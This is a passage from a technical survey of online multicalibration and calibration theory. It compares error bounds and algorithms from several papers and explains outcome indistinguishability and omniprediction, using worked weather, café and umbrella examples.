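| Garg and colleagues | Binned, squared ($L_2$), swap | $T^{3/4}$ | An online regression learner for each forecast value |
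| Ghuge and colleagues, first method | Binned, absolute ($L_1$) | $T^{2/3}$ | Nothing, since it lists the class |
| Ghuge and colleagues, second method | Binned, absolute ($L_1$) | $T^{3/4}$ | One search of the class per round |
| Hu and colleagues | Binned, squared ($L_2$), swap | $T^{1/3}$ | Two online learners for each forecast value |
| Farina and Perdomo | Unbinned | $\sqrt{T}$ | One online learner and an EVI solver |

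The growth rates in different rows aren't directly comparable, because squaring makes small errors smaller. A squared error of $T^{1/3}$ guarantees an absolute error of at most $\sqrt{T \cdot T^{1/3}} = T^{2/3}$. The same conversion gives an absolute error of at most $T^{7/8}$ for the result of Garg and colleagues.

The second method of Ghuge and colleagues improved the absolute error from $T^{7/8}$ to $T^{3/4}$. It also needs a different kind of oracle, one that searches a completed record rather than learning as the rounds go by. Their result requires that groups have values 0 and 1, and that either the forecaster knows in advance which contexts can come up or the contexts satisfy a separation condition. The oracle must also find the group and the sign pattern that together give the largest error, so the single call per round may take a lot of computation. Their first method can handle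 linear functions of $d$ variables by listing a fine enough grid of them, but the running time is then of order $T^{d/2}$, which is $10^{20}$ steps for ten variables and 10,000 rounds.

Hu and colleagues remove those restrictions and reach a better rate. For each forecast value and each sign, a separate learner searches for a function of the context that correlates with the residuals at that value. A method similar to Hedge weights these functions, and the forecaster mixes two neighbouring forecasts. For a million rounds, about 100 forecast values and 200 learners are enough. They interpret the question as being about squared error, and their result is stronger than it requires, since $T^{1/3}$ is smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. The method also works for medians and other quantiles, but each forecast has to be a single number.

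Farina and Perdomo show that a single learner is enough to control the unbinned error, for vectors as well as numbers. If a class has a learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the error is of the same order. For the absolute binned error, no method can reach $\sqrt{T}$ in general, however much computation it uses.

Garg and colleagues named a slightly different problem as their main open one: achieving the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for omniprediction, in which one stream of forecasts serves many users with different loss functions. The unbinned error is enough for this. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim had already solved the case of binary outcomes, and the reduction extends their result to outcomes with several categories.

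With these methods, multicalibration is only a little harder than learning over the class, but learning over a hard class remains hard. For many rich classes, nobody knows an efficient online learner with a guarantee, so a practitioner would have to use a heuristic. Garg and colleagues note that online gradient descent often does well in practice even where worst-case guarantees are missing.

### Late and missing outcomes

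The reduction works with any no-regret learner, so a learner built for a harder setting gives a forecaster for that setting. Farina and Perdomo use this to address two problems common in practice.

In the first, outcomes arrive late. A doctor who estimates the chance of a disease may learn the answer only at a follow-up visit, after seeing many other patients. The forecaster can still solve each EVI on time, because this requires only the context and the learner's current test. The learner updates whenever an outcome arrives. If the outcome of round $t$ arrives $d_t$ rounds later, a version of gradient descent for delayed losses gives an error of order $\sqrt{T + \sum_t d_t}$ for tests built from features. With 10,000 rounds and every outcome delayed by 30 rounds, the square root is about 557, compared with 141 when every outcome arrives before the next forecast ($d_t = 1$).

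The second problem is censoring, where the forecaster never sees some outcomes. A bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and it grants loans only when its forecast of repayment is high enough. To learn about applicants the bank would otherwise reject, the forecaster must sometimes explore. With a small probability $\gamma$, it announces a fixed distribution, such as a high forecast of repayment, that guarantees it will see the outcome. The learner uses only these rounds and divides their losses by $\gamma$, so that on average they represent all rounds.

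Exploring adds an error of up to about $\gamma T$, because the forecasts in those rounds ignore the applicant. Exploring less often makes the learner's losses larger, and its regret grows to about $\sqrt{T}/\gamma$. The two terms are equal when $\gamma = T^{-1/4}$, which gives a total error of order $T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 applications, the bank would have to explore on one in ten, and each term would add about 1,000 to the error bound, compared with a bound of about 100 without censoring. The guarantee also holds only against a weaker adversary, who fixes each outcome before the forecaster chooses a distribution.

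## How small can the error be made?

With a fixed class of tests, a forecaster can keep the total error under the unbinned definition to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Under the binned definition with groups, no forecaster can in general do better than the order of $T^{2/3}$. After a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The best rate for ordinary calibration, which has bins but no groups, is somewhere between the two, but its exact value is unknown.

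The table gives the best bounds for worst-case sequences, without constants and logarithmic factors. Some forecaster guarantees an error no larger than the upper bound, and no forecaster can guarantee an error smaller than the lower bound.

| Definition | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unbinned, fixed finite class of bounded tests | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ for some classes |
| Smooth calibration | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
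| Binned, no groups (ordinary calibration) | $T^{0.66295}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Binned, fixed number of groups that ignore the forecast | $T^{0.66295}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Binned, about $\log^3 T$ groups that ignore the forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Binned, three groups that depend on the forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Binned with groups, outcomes of dimension $d$ | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ |

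### Fixed classes of tests

The reduction to no-regret learning lets a forecaster keep the error to about $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$ for a list of $n$ bounded tests. The error is also of order $\sqrt{T}$ for tests that are weighted sums of bounded features, if the norm of the weights has a fixed limit.

Some classes of tests allow a much smaller error. A forecaster who copies yesterday's weather has a total residual of at most 1, so the error need not grow when the only tests are the constants $1$ and $-1$.

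Fair coin tosses do not force an error of order $\sqrt{T}$ for every richer class. Forecasting 1/2 for every toss leaves a total residual of that order, but the forecaster can keep the total smaller by forecasting slightly more than 1/2 when it is positive and slightly less when it is negative. Ji and Gu recount a 2024 result of Qiao and Zheng that, against fair coin tosses, such corrections keep even the smooth calibration error down to a power of $\log T$.

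Ji and Gu therefore use an adversary who makes corrections expensive. Let $S$ be the total residual so far and let $r = \sqrt{T}/3$. The chance of rain on the next day is

$$q = \frac12 + \frac{S}{4r} .$$

Over 10,000 rounds, $r$ is about 33, so a total of $+20$ makes the chance of rain 0.65. To lower the total by 0.01 in expectation against a fair coin, the forecaster would predict 0.51, which would raise the error on the test $\tfrac12 - p$ by $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. Against this adversary it has to predict 0.66, which raises that error by $0.16 \times 0.01 = 0.0016$. With a fair coin, many tiny corrections add almost no error, because halving a correction quarters the error it adds, but against this adversary halving a small correction only roughly halves it.

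If the total still reaches $r$ in size, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on if the total is positive and never if it is negative, so the total can't shrink again. Either way, the forecaster has a large error on some test. Ji and Gu prove that the largest error on the four tests $1$, $-1$, $1-p$ and $-p$ is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$ in expectation. The deterministic forecaster with the two features $1$ and $p$ keeps all four errors below $2\sqrt{T}$. Both bounds grow as $\sqrt{T}$, so only the constant is still uncertain. Over a million rounds, the bounds are 58 and 2,000. The four tests also belong to the class for smooth calibration, where other forecasters had already achieved $\sqrt{T}$.

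### Where $T^{2/3}$ comes from

The expected calibration error (ECE) with $N$ bins is the largest error over $2^N$ sign patterns. Putting $n = 2^N$ into the bound $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$ gives

$$2\sqrt{T N \ln 2} \approx 1.7\sqrt{TN} .$$

If the number of bins is fixed, this is still of order $\sqrt{T}$. With ten bins and a million rounds, it is about 5,300. The trouble starts when the definition sorts rounds by exact forecast value. Forecasts then have to repeat, or their residuals would never cancel, so the forecaster rounds each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. This moves it by at most $1/(2N)$ and adds at most $T/(2N)$ to the error:

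$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{TN\ln 2} + \frac{T}{2N} .$$

More bins make the first term larger and the second smaller. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when $\sqrt{TN} = T/N$, which gives $N = T^{1/3}$, and both are then $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds:

| Bins $N$ | $\sqrt{TN}$ | Rounding, $T/N$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 103,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
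| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 32,623 |

With the constants included, 100 bins give a bound of about 21,700 for the announced distributions, or 0.022 per round. For the forecasts actually drawn, the martingale bound adds at most about 12,000 with 95 percent probability.

Adding groups increases this only slightly. With $|G|$ groups there are $|G| \times 2^N$ tests, so the logarithm becomes $N \ln 2 + \ln |G|$. For 100 bins, a million groups raise the first term by about 10 percent, from about 16,700 to 18,200.

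Collina and colleagues explain the same rate with a forecaster who knows the true chance of rain every day and rounds it to one of $N$ values. Suppose the forecaster uses 100 values for 10,000 days each. Even if the forecasts are right, the number of wet days at a forecast near 1/2 will typically differ from its expected value by about 40. The ECE adds up the sizes of these differences, so they can't cancel, and the total is again of order $\sqrt{TN}$. Rounding the true probabilities therefore also gives a rate of $T^{2/3}$, and the forecaster would have to depart from those probabilities deliberately to do better.

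### Ordinary calibration: cancelling old errors

Without groups, a forecaster can reduce its calibration error by departing from the true probabilities, which Hart's minimax argument lets us assume it knows. Suppose the forecasts of 0.6 have a total residual of $+30$, so they have been too low on average. If the forecaster says 0.6 again on a day when the true chance is 0.55, the expected residual is $-0.05$, which reduces the surplus. About 600 such days would remove it.

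A surplus at 0.6 can only be reduced this way on days when the chance is below 0.6, and a shortfall only on days when it is above. Qiao and Valiant turned this restriction into a game in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, and Dagan and co-authors extended it in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. The extended game has a row of $n$ cells, which stand for narrow ranges of forecasts. In each round:

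1. One player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, which stands for the day's chance of rain.
2. The other player, the labeler, may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to the right.
3. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the cell, which stands for a new surplus or shortfall there.

The pointer wants many signs to survive and the labeler wants few. If the pointer could always save a fixed fraction of the $n$ signs, a calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$ would be optimal up to logarithmic factors. If the labeler can instead hold the number of survivors to the order of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ after $n$ rounds, a forecaster can achieve an error of order $T^{2/3 - \varepsilon/18}$. Dagan and co-authors found a labelling strategy that does this for some tiny $\varepsilon > 0$, which improved on the $T^{2/3}$ bound that had been the best known for more than two decades.

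They did not give a value for the improvement. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. They improved both the labelling strategy and the conversion from the game to calibration, which now gives the exponent

$$\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon \approx 0.034$. In this conversion $\varepsilon$ is always less than 1, so even a much better labelling strategy could not bring the exponent down to 0.6. Reaching the lower bound, if that is possible at all, would take a different conversion.

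These proofs use the minimax theorem, so they show that a forecaster exists without giving an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with an error exponent that is also slightly below 2/3.

For many years the best lower bound was $\sqrt{T}$, from an argument using coin tosses. Qiao and Valiant raised the exponent to 0.528, and Dagan and co-authors raised it to 0.54389, using an adversary whose outcomes do not depend on the forecasts. Ignoring constants, the optimal error over a million rounds is therefore between about 1,800 and 9,500. The gap is wider for the squared version of the ECE, for which *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) lists an upper bound of $T^{1/3}$ and a lower bound of $T^{0.086}$.

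### Three groups that prevent cancelling

Until January 2026, nobody knew whether multicalibration had the same optimal rate as ordinary calibration. Collina and colleagues then proved that it doesn't, by showing that three groups are enough to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$.

In their construction, the context $x$ is the true chance of rain. It cycles through a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values between 1/4 and 3/4, and it then rains with probability $x$, independently each day. The forecaster could simply repeat the context, so finding the right probability is not the difficulty. The groups sort the rounds by how far the forecast $p$ is from the context:

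- overshoot, where $p \ge x + \eta$;
- undershoot, where $p \le x - \eta$;
- roughly honest, where $p$ is within $\eta$ of $x$.

The margin $\eta$ is a small multiple of $T^{-1/3}$, less than half the spacing of the grid. Every round belongs to exactly one group.

Suppose there are a million rounds with 50 possible chances of rain, spaced 0.01 apart and each occurring 20,000 times, and let $\eta = 0.002$. If the forecaster overshoots or undershoots on half of the rounds, the expected residual is $-0.002$ or lower on each overshoot and $+0.002$ or higher on each undershoot. Within each of these two groups, the expected residuals have the same sign, so they don't cancel. Their absolute values total at least 1,000 over the 500,000 rounds, so at least one group has an expected error of 500 or more.

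Now suppose the forecaster is always roughly honest. Forecasts for different contexts then never coincide, because the ranges around the grid points don't overlap, so chance deviations in one context can't cancel those in another. Each context's number of wet days differs from its expected value by about 54 on average, which gives a total of about 2,700 over 50 contexts. The small departures that the group allows can reduce this total by at most 2,000, and a smaller $\eta$ would lower that maximum.

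The forecaster might also try to be honest about a context only until its running total happens to be near zero, then overshoot or undershoot. Collina and colleagues show that this doesn't help enough. If the forecaster is honest in a fixed share of a context's rounds, the expected size of the context's total is still on the order of the square root of the number of rounds. If the share is smaller, the forecaster overshoots and undershoots too often. The numbers above are well below 10,000 because the constants are small, but they all grow like $T^{2/3}$.

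The same example shows why the trick from ordinary calibration fails. If the chance is 0.55 and the forecaster says 0.60 to reduce an old surplus, that round falls in the overshoot group, but the surplus belongs to the honest group. The honest group's total at 0.60 therefore stays the same, and the overshoot group gains an error of its own.

So the harder rate comes from letting group membership depend on the forecast, and it doesn't require many groups or overlapping ones. But the proven difference between the two problems is still small. The ratio of $T^{2/3}$ to Dai and Fishelson's upper bound is $T^{0.0037}$, which is about 1.05 at a million rounds and reaches 2 only at around $10^{81}$ rounds. If the true exponent for ordinary calibration were 0.54389, the ratio at a million rounds would be about 5.5.

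### Groups that ignore the forecast

The groups in the original fairness condition depend only on the context. If their number is fixed, multicalibration is harder than ordinary calibration by at most a constant factor. The forecaster runs a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for each pattern of group membership. With three groups there are eight patterns, such as "in the first and third but not the second". The context determines the pattern, so the forecaster knows which copy to use before it forecasts, which it would not know if the groups depended on the forecast.

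The error within a group is at most the sum of the errors of the copies. If each of the eight copies handles an eighth of the rounds, the sum is

$$8 \times (T/8)^{0.663} \approx 2\,T^{0.663} .$$

Twenty groups can produce about a million patterns, and the factor can be as large as 107. These factors do not change the growth rate while the number of groups stays fixed. But $c \log_2 T$ groups can produce $T^c$ patterns, and the extra factor then makes the bound worse than $T^{2/3}$ once $c$ exceeds about 0.011. Any proof that multicalibration is harder for such groups must therefore let their number grow with $T$.

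Collina and colleagues prove this for a family of about $\log^3 T$ groups. The context is again the mean outcome and takes about $T^{1/3}$ values on a grid, but each outcome is now the context plus or minus 1/4, with equal probability. The groups are built from Walsh functions, the patterns of $+1$ and $-1$ on the grid that form the rows of a Hadamard matrix. Each Walsh function except the constant one divides the grid into two halves. The family consists of these halves and the group of all rounds.

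None of these groups measures an overshoot directly, so the proof uses a linear combination of them. For any forecast value $v$, consider the pattern that is $+1$ at contexts above $v$ and $-1$ at contexts below it. Weighting the residuals at $v$ by this pattern and adding them up gives, in expectation, the total distance between the forecast and the true means. The pattern is a linear combination of Walsh functions, and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to order $\log T$. So if the multicalibration error is $E$, the total distance $A$ between forecasts and true means is at most of order $E \log T$.

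The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. If $E$ were much smaller than $T^{2/3}$, then $A$ would be small too, and the forecasts would be close to the true means on average.
2. The means take about $T^{1/3}$ different values, so the forecaster would have to spread its forecasts over many values as well.
3. Chance deviations would then build up at each of these values. Collina and colleagues prove that their total size is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the forecaster chooses each value in the light of past deviations.
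4. The error in the group of all rounds is at least this total minus $A$, which contradicts the assumption that $E$ is much smaller than $T^{2/3}$.

The full set of Walsh functions has about $T^{1/3}$ members, and a random sample of order $\log^3 T$ of them approximates the patterns well enough. Sampling helps only for very long records. At a million rounds, for example, $T^{1/3}$ is 100 while $\log^3 T$ is about 2,600.

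The lower bound of $T^{2/3}$ on total error is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$ per round, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ per round takes at least about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. This matches the $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples that batch multicalibration requires. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also covers error measures that raise each gap to a power $p$ between 1 and 2, which require about $1/\varepsilon^{3/p}$ samples.

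### Easier sequences

Real weather is rarely as hard to forecast as these constructions. If the chance of rain never changes, a forecaster can divide time into periods of doubling length and, throughout each period, forecast the average outcome of all earlier periods. Liu and colleagues show that the ECE of this method is of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this case, up to logarithmic factors, but it fails completely on arbitrary sequences. Two groups independently looked for one algorithm that does well in both cases and published their results in May 2026.

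The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* starts with a single bin from 0 to 1 and splits a bin in half once it has used it often enough. In a bin of width $w$ with $M$ forecasts, rounding costs about $Mw$, while chance and learning cost about $\sqrt{ML}$, where $L$ is a logarithm of the number of rounds and groups. The two costs are equal at

$$M = \frac{L}{w^2} ,$$

which is when the bin splits. For a million rounds without groups, $L$ is about 15. The first bin splits after 15 rounds, a bin of width 1/8 after about 950 forecasts, and a bin of width 1/64 after about 61,000.

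If the chance of rain is always 0.3, forecasts far from 0.3 soon show a consistent error, so the forecaster stops using those bins and they never split. Only a few bins near 0.3 become narrow. This avoids the extra error that would come from using 100 equally fine bins, and the error falls to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. If an adversary chooses the outcomes, more bins split and the error rises to $T^{2/3}$ at most. The same algorithm works in both cases, without being told in advance which one applies.

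Between these extremes, the bound depends on how the chance of rain changes:

- If it is constant on each of $J$ stretches of time, the error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$. Four stretches in a million rounds give 2,000. This beats $T^{2/3}$ as long as there are fewer than 100 stretches.
- If it drifts, let $C$ be the sum of its distances from its median. The error is then of order $\sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3}$. An average distance of 0.01 gives $C = 10{,}000$ and an error of about 3,200.

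Liu and colleagues, who consider only calibration without groups, first proved the bound for drift, while the other paper first proved the bound for stretches. After seeing each other's work, each team also obtained the other's bound. Liu and colleagues also prove adaptive bounds for the squared error, which grows only like $\log^2 T$ when the chance is constant.

With groups, the chance may change every round without making the problem hard, provided the changes can be described using the groups. Suppose a hospital classes patients as routine, elevated, high or critical, and everyone in a class has the same risk. Let the groups be "all patients", "elevated or worse", "high or worse" and "critical". The error is then of order $\sqrt{BKT}$, where $K = 4$ is the number of risk levels and $B$ measures how large the coefficients must be to express "the risk is above this threshold" as a combination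 of groups. Here $B$ is at most 3, so for a million patients $\sqrt{BKT}$ is at most about 3,500. The Walsh construction is hard because it has many more risk levels relative to $T$. Its $K$ is about $T^{1/3}$ and its $B$ is logarithmic, so the same formula gives $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

### Outcomes with several dimensions

The argument for $T^{2/3}$ extends to forecasts with $d$ coordinates, such as rainfall and wind speed, or the probabilities of $d+1$ kinds of weather. Dividing each coordinate into $N$ steps gives about $N^d$ cells, so the chance term becomes $\sqrt{T N^d}$, while rounding still costs about $T/N$. They are equal at $N = T^{1/(d+2)}$, which gives an error of

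$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)} .$$

Farina and Perdomo obtain this bound from their reduction, using one test for each combination of group, cell, coordinate and sign. The bound holds even for the stricter swap version of the error. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 per round takes $100^{d+2}$ rounds, which is a million for $d = 1$ and $10^{24}$ for $d = 10$. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of rounds by 100. With groups, this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors when $d$ is fixed.

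Again, the worst case may be far from the typical one. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, from October 2026, considers $n$ possible outcomes whose true probabilities vary in only $s$ dimensions. Suppose there are 11 kinds of weather, and each day's probabilities are a mixture of the same three patterns, one for each season of a tropical climate. All such mixtures lie in a plane, so $s$ is at most 2. The error is of order

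$$n^{1/(s+2)}\,T^{(s+1)/(s+2)} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best possible. The algorithm forms candidate forecasts from averages of past outcomes, and adds a candidate only if it is far enough from those it already has. A plane has room for far fewer well-separated points than a ten-dimensional set, so the list stays short without the algorithm knowing $s$.

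For a million rounds, the formula gives about 58,000 with $s = 2$ and 386,000 with $s = 10$. But the theorem's bound is this value multiplied by a squared logarithm, which is about 400 here, so the bound guarantees nothing for records of this length. It shows how the error grows but gives little information about its size in practice.

Without groups, a forecaster can make the number of rounds it needs depend less on dimension if it accepts lower accuracy. Suppose it forecasts rain in each of $d$ cities and aims for an average error of $\varepsilon$ per round. According to *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), Foster and Vohra's algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in $d$, at least $(1/\varepsilon)^{cd}$ for some constant $c$. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduces this to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is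 polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

Their algorithm uses no grid. Each round, it stores a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights proportional to $1, \tfrac13, \tfrac15, \dots$ from the newest to the oldest. It then draws its forecast from the stored averages, using the same weights. If the first three days in one city were wet, dry and wet, the new average there is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac15}{1 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac15} \approx 0.78 ,$$

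and the forecaster announces it with probability 0.65. Otherwise it announces one of the two older averages. Because the forecaster keeps returning to stored averages, forecasts repeat often enough for residuals to cancel.

The drawback is that $1/\varepsilon$ appears in the exponent, so halving the error can square the number of rounds needed. Some growth in the exponent is unavoidable when forecasting one event with $d$ possible outcomes. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that the power of $d$ must grow at least roughly like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This rules out any bound of the form $\mathrm{poly}(d) \cdot T^{1-\delta}$ with the same $\delta > 0$ for all dimensions, because the same power of $d$ would then be enough for every $\varepsilon$.

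## What can a user of multicalibrated forecasts conclude?

A user of multicalibrated forecasts can treat them as true probabilities when adding up any quantity that the test class covers. The total over the record will be close to what it would have been if the outcomes had been drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. A user who acts on the forecasts will therefore have a total loss little more than that of the best of many fixed rules, though neither conclusion applies to any single day.

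### Outcomes that look like draws from the forecasts

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed judging a predictor by whether an observer can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with its forecasts. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, define an online version. The observer computes some function $f(x, p, y)$ of the context, the forecast and the outcome in each round, and adds up the results. For binary outcomes, let $\tilde y$ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a class of functions if, for every $f$ in the class, the difference

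$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[f(x_t,p,y_t)\bigr] - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t,\ \tilde y \sim p}\bigl[f(x_t,p,\tilde y)\bigr]$$

is sublinear in absolute value, whatever Nature does.

For binary outcomes, this is multicalibration in other words. Perdomo and Recht give the short proof. Since $y$ is 0 or 1,

$$f(x,p,y) = f(x,p,0) + y\,\Delta f(x,p), \qquad \Delta f(x,p) = f(x,p,1) - f(x,p,0) .$$

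Averaging over the simulated outcome replaces $y$ with $p$. The term $f(x,p,0)$ cancels when we subtract, which leaves $\Delta f(x,p)\,(y-p)$. The difference between the real and simulated totals therefore equals $\mathrm{MCErr}_T(\Delta f)$, the multicalibration error on the test $\Delta f$. To bound its absolute value, we need both $\Delta f$ and $-\Delta f$ in the class.

Suppose a café on the coast loses 100 euros on every wet day. In the ten-day record, the forecaster who always said 0.6 implied an expected loss of $5 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 300$ euros over the five coast days, but four of those days were wet and the café lost 400. The difference is 100 times the error of $+1$ on the coast test. Forecasts of 0.8 on the coast give an expected loss of 400 euros, which matches the actual loss.

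Even if each outcome occurred with its forecast probability, the difference would typically be of order $\sqrt{T}$, as Farina and Perdomo point out. Multicalibration algorithms therefore do about as well on outcomes chosen by an adversary as the true probabilities would do on random outcomes.

In the extreme case where the class contains every efficient computation, Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor that passes all of these tests to a scientific hypothesis that observation alone cannot refute. For smaller classes, the claim is much weaker. Farina and Perdomo stress that their guarantee does not make the forecasts close to a true distribution, and an arbitrary sequence has no such distribution.

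When the outcomes are categories, such as dry, rainy and snowy, the same algebra works with a test vector that lists the value of $f$ for each category. Numerical outcomes are harder because $f$ may be nonlinear in $y$. To handle this, Farina and Perdomo treat powers and products of the outcomes as further outcomes to forecast. In one of their examples, the forecaster announces a joint distribution of daily rainfall in all 50 US states, and the tests cover each state's amount and each product of two amounts, weighted by linear functions of the context. If a storm that hits Massachusetts usually hits Rhode Island too, the joint distribution has to reflect that. A forecaster who got every state's average right but treated the states as independent would fail the test on the product of those two states' amounts.

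### One forecast for many users

Most users want forecasts so that they can make decisions. Let $\ell(a, y)$ be a user's loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. A user who takes the forecast at face value picks the action with the lowest expected loss under it:

$$\pi_\ell(p) = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p}\bigl[\ell(a,\tilde y)\bigr] .$$

An omnipredictor is a forecaster for whom this works well for every loss in a family $\mathcal{L}$, compared with every rule $c$ in a set $C$. A rule chooses an action from the context alone. Formally,

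$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[\ell(\pi_\ell(p), y_t)\bigr] \;\le\; \min_{c \in C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(c(x_t), y_t) + o(T) \quad\text{for every } \ell \in \mathcal{L},$$

where $o(T)$ stands for a sublinear amount. The best rule may be different for each user. Garg and colleagues introduced this online version. Normally, someone with a new loss function would have to train a new model for it. An omnipredictor's users only have to apply their own $\pi_\ell$ to the same forecasts.

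Two kinds of test are enough. For binary outcomes, they are

$$h_\ell(p) = \ell(\pi_\ell(p),1) - \ell(\pi_\ell(p),0), \qquad h_{\ell,c}(x) = -\bigl[\ell(c(x),1) - \ell(c(x),0)\bigr] .$$

The decision test $h_\ell$ checks the loss from following the forecasts, and the rule test $h_{\ell,c}$ checks the loss from following the rule $c$. If the error on every such test is at most $E$, the proof takes three steps:

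1. The user's actual total loss is at most $E$ above the loss that the forecasts implied, by the decision test.
2. The loss that the forecasts implied is no higher than the loss they implied for the rule $c$, because $\pi_\ell(p)$ is the best action under the forecast in every round.
3. The loss that the forecasts implied for $c$ is at most $E$ above the actual loss of $c$, by the rule test.

The loss from following the forecasts is therefore at most $2E$ higher than the loss from following any rule in $C$. This argument comes from *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which calls the condition in the first step decision outcome indistinguishability (decision OI) and the condition in the third step hypothesis OI. That paper works with a fixed population, and Farina and Perdomo state the proof for online forecasts with several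 outcome categories.

Suppose a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it gives a loss of 1, for the inconvenience, and getting wet without it gives a loss of 2. If the forecast probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is $2p$, so the commuter carries it when $p$ is at least 1/2. The decision test equals 2 for forecasts below 1/2, because rain then adds 2 to the loss, and 0 for all other forecasts, because the loss is then the same whether or not it rains.

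In the ten-day record with a forecast of 0.6 everywhere, the commuter carries the umbrella every day and pays 10. Compare this with the rule "carry it only on the coast", which costs 5 on the coast and $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the two wet days in the hills, so 9 in total. The three steps look like this:

| | Following the forecast | Carrying only on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost implied by the forecasts | 10 | $5 + 5 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 11$ |
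| Actual cost | 10 | 9 |

According to the forecasts, the rule was worse by 1, but in fact it was better by 1. The decision test has an error of 0, while the rule test has an error of $11 - 9 = 2$. This error comes from the hills, where the forecasts were too high. If the forecaster says 0.8 on the coast and 0.4 in the hills, both errors are 0 and the commuter pays 9.

People with different losses can use the same forecasts. The next table adds a photographer, for whom getting wet is a large loss, and a hiker, who dislikes carrying things. The last column gives the rule with the lowest loss among the four that depend only on the place.

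| User | Carrying | Getting wet | Carries from | Cost with 0.6 everywhere | Cost with 0.8 and 0.4 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Photographer | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hiker | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

The better forecasts match the best rule for all three users, although the forecaster didn't need to know anyone's costs. The photographer gains nothing from them because 0.6 and 0.4 lead to the same decision.

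With 100 users, 1,000 rules and losses between 0 and 1, there are 100,100 tests. The bound for Hedge, the algorithm that reweights a finite list of tests, is about 6,800 over a million rounds. Each user's average loss is therefore at most about 0.014 above that of the best rule for that user. The comparison takes the outcomes as given. This is harmless when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since that doesn't affect the rain, but the comparison means less if a different action would have changed the outcome.

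### Which tests the users need

The decision tests depend only on the forecast, and the rule tests depend only on the context. Gopalan and colleagues therefore need two separate conditions, calibration and multiaccuracy, instead of calibration within every group. Multiaccuracy has to hold for the functions $h_{\ell,c}$, which can be more complicated than the rules. When each rule chooses between two actions, as in the umbrella example, these functions are no more complicated than the rules, because the rule test is a weighted sum of a group's test and the constant test.

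Full calibration is also more than the users need. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) shows that testing the forecasts with threshold functions is enough. A threshold function has one value below some number $\theta$ and another above it. As the forecast rises, the user moves towards actions that do relatively better in the rain, so $h_\ell(p)$ can only fall or stay the same. The commuter's test falls once, from 2 to 0. Any function that never rises is a combination of threshold functions with positive weights, plus a constant.

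This makes the class much smaller. Calibration on a grid of 100 forecast values requires $2^{100}$ sign patterns, while about 100 thresholds cover every bounded loss on that grid. Okoroafor and colleagues obtain an omniprediction error of order $\sqrt{T \log |C|}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a finite set of rules and a family of losses that includes all bounded convex ones. This is nearly the best possible rate for a single loss, so serving users with other losses in the family barely worsens the rate.

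Smooth tests are not enough for the commuter, whose decision changes abruptly at 1/2. Under Dawid's threshold rule, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and the Bayesian forecaster alternates between 1/2 and slightly less. On odd days the commuter carries an umbrella and it stays dry, for a loss of 1. On even days the commuter leaves it at home and gets wet, for a loss of 2. After 1,000 days the total loss is 1,500, compared with 1,000 for always carrying the umbrella. The decision test detects the problem, with an error of about 503, but every smooth calibration test has an error below 2.4. As with ordinary calibration, only a forecaster who randomises can guarantee a small error on a decision test like this.

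### Predicting what a decision will cost

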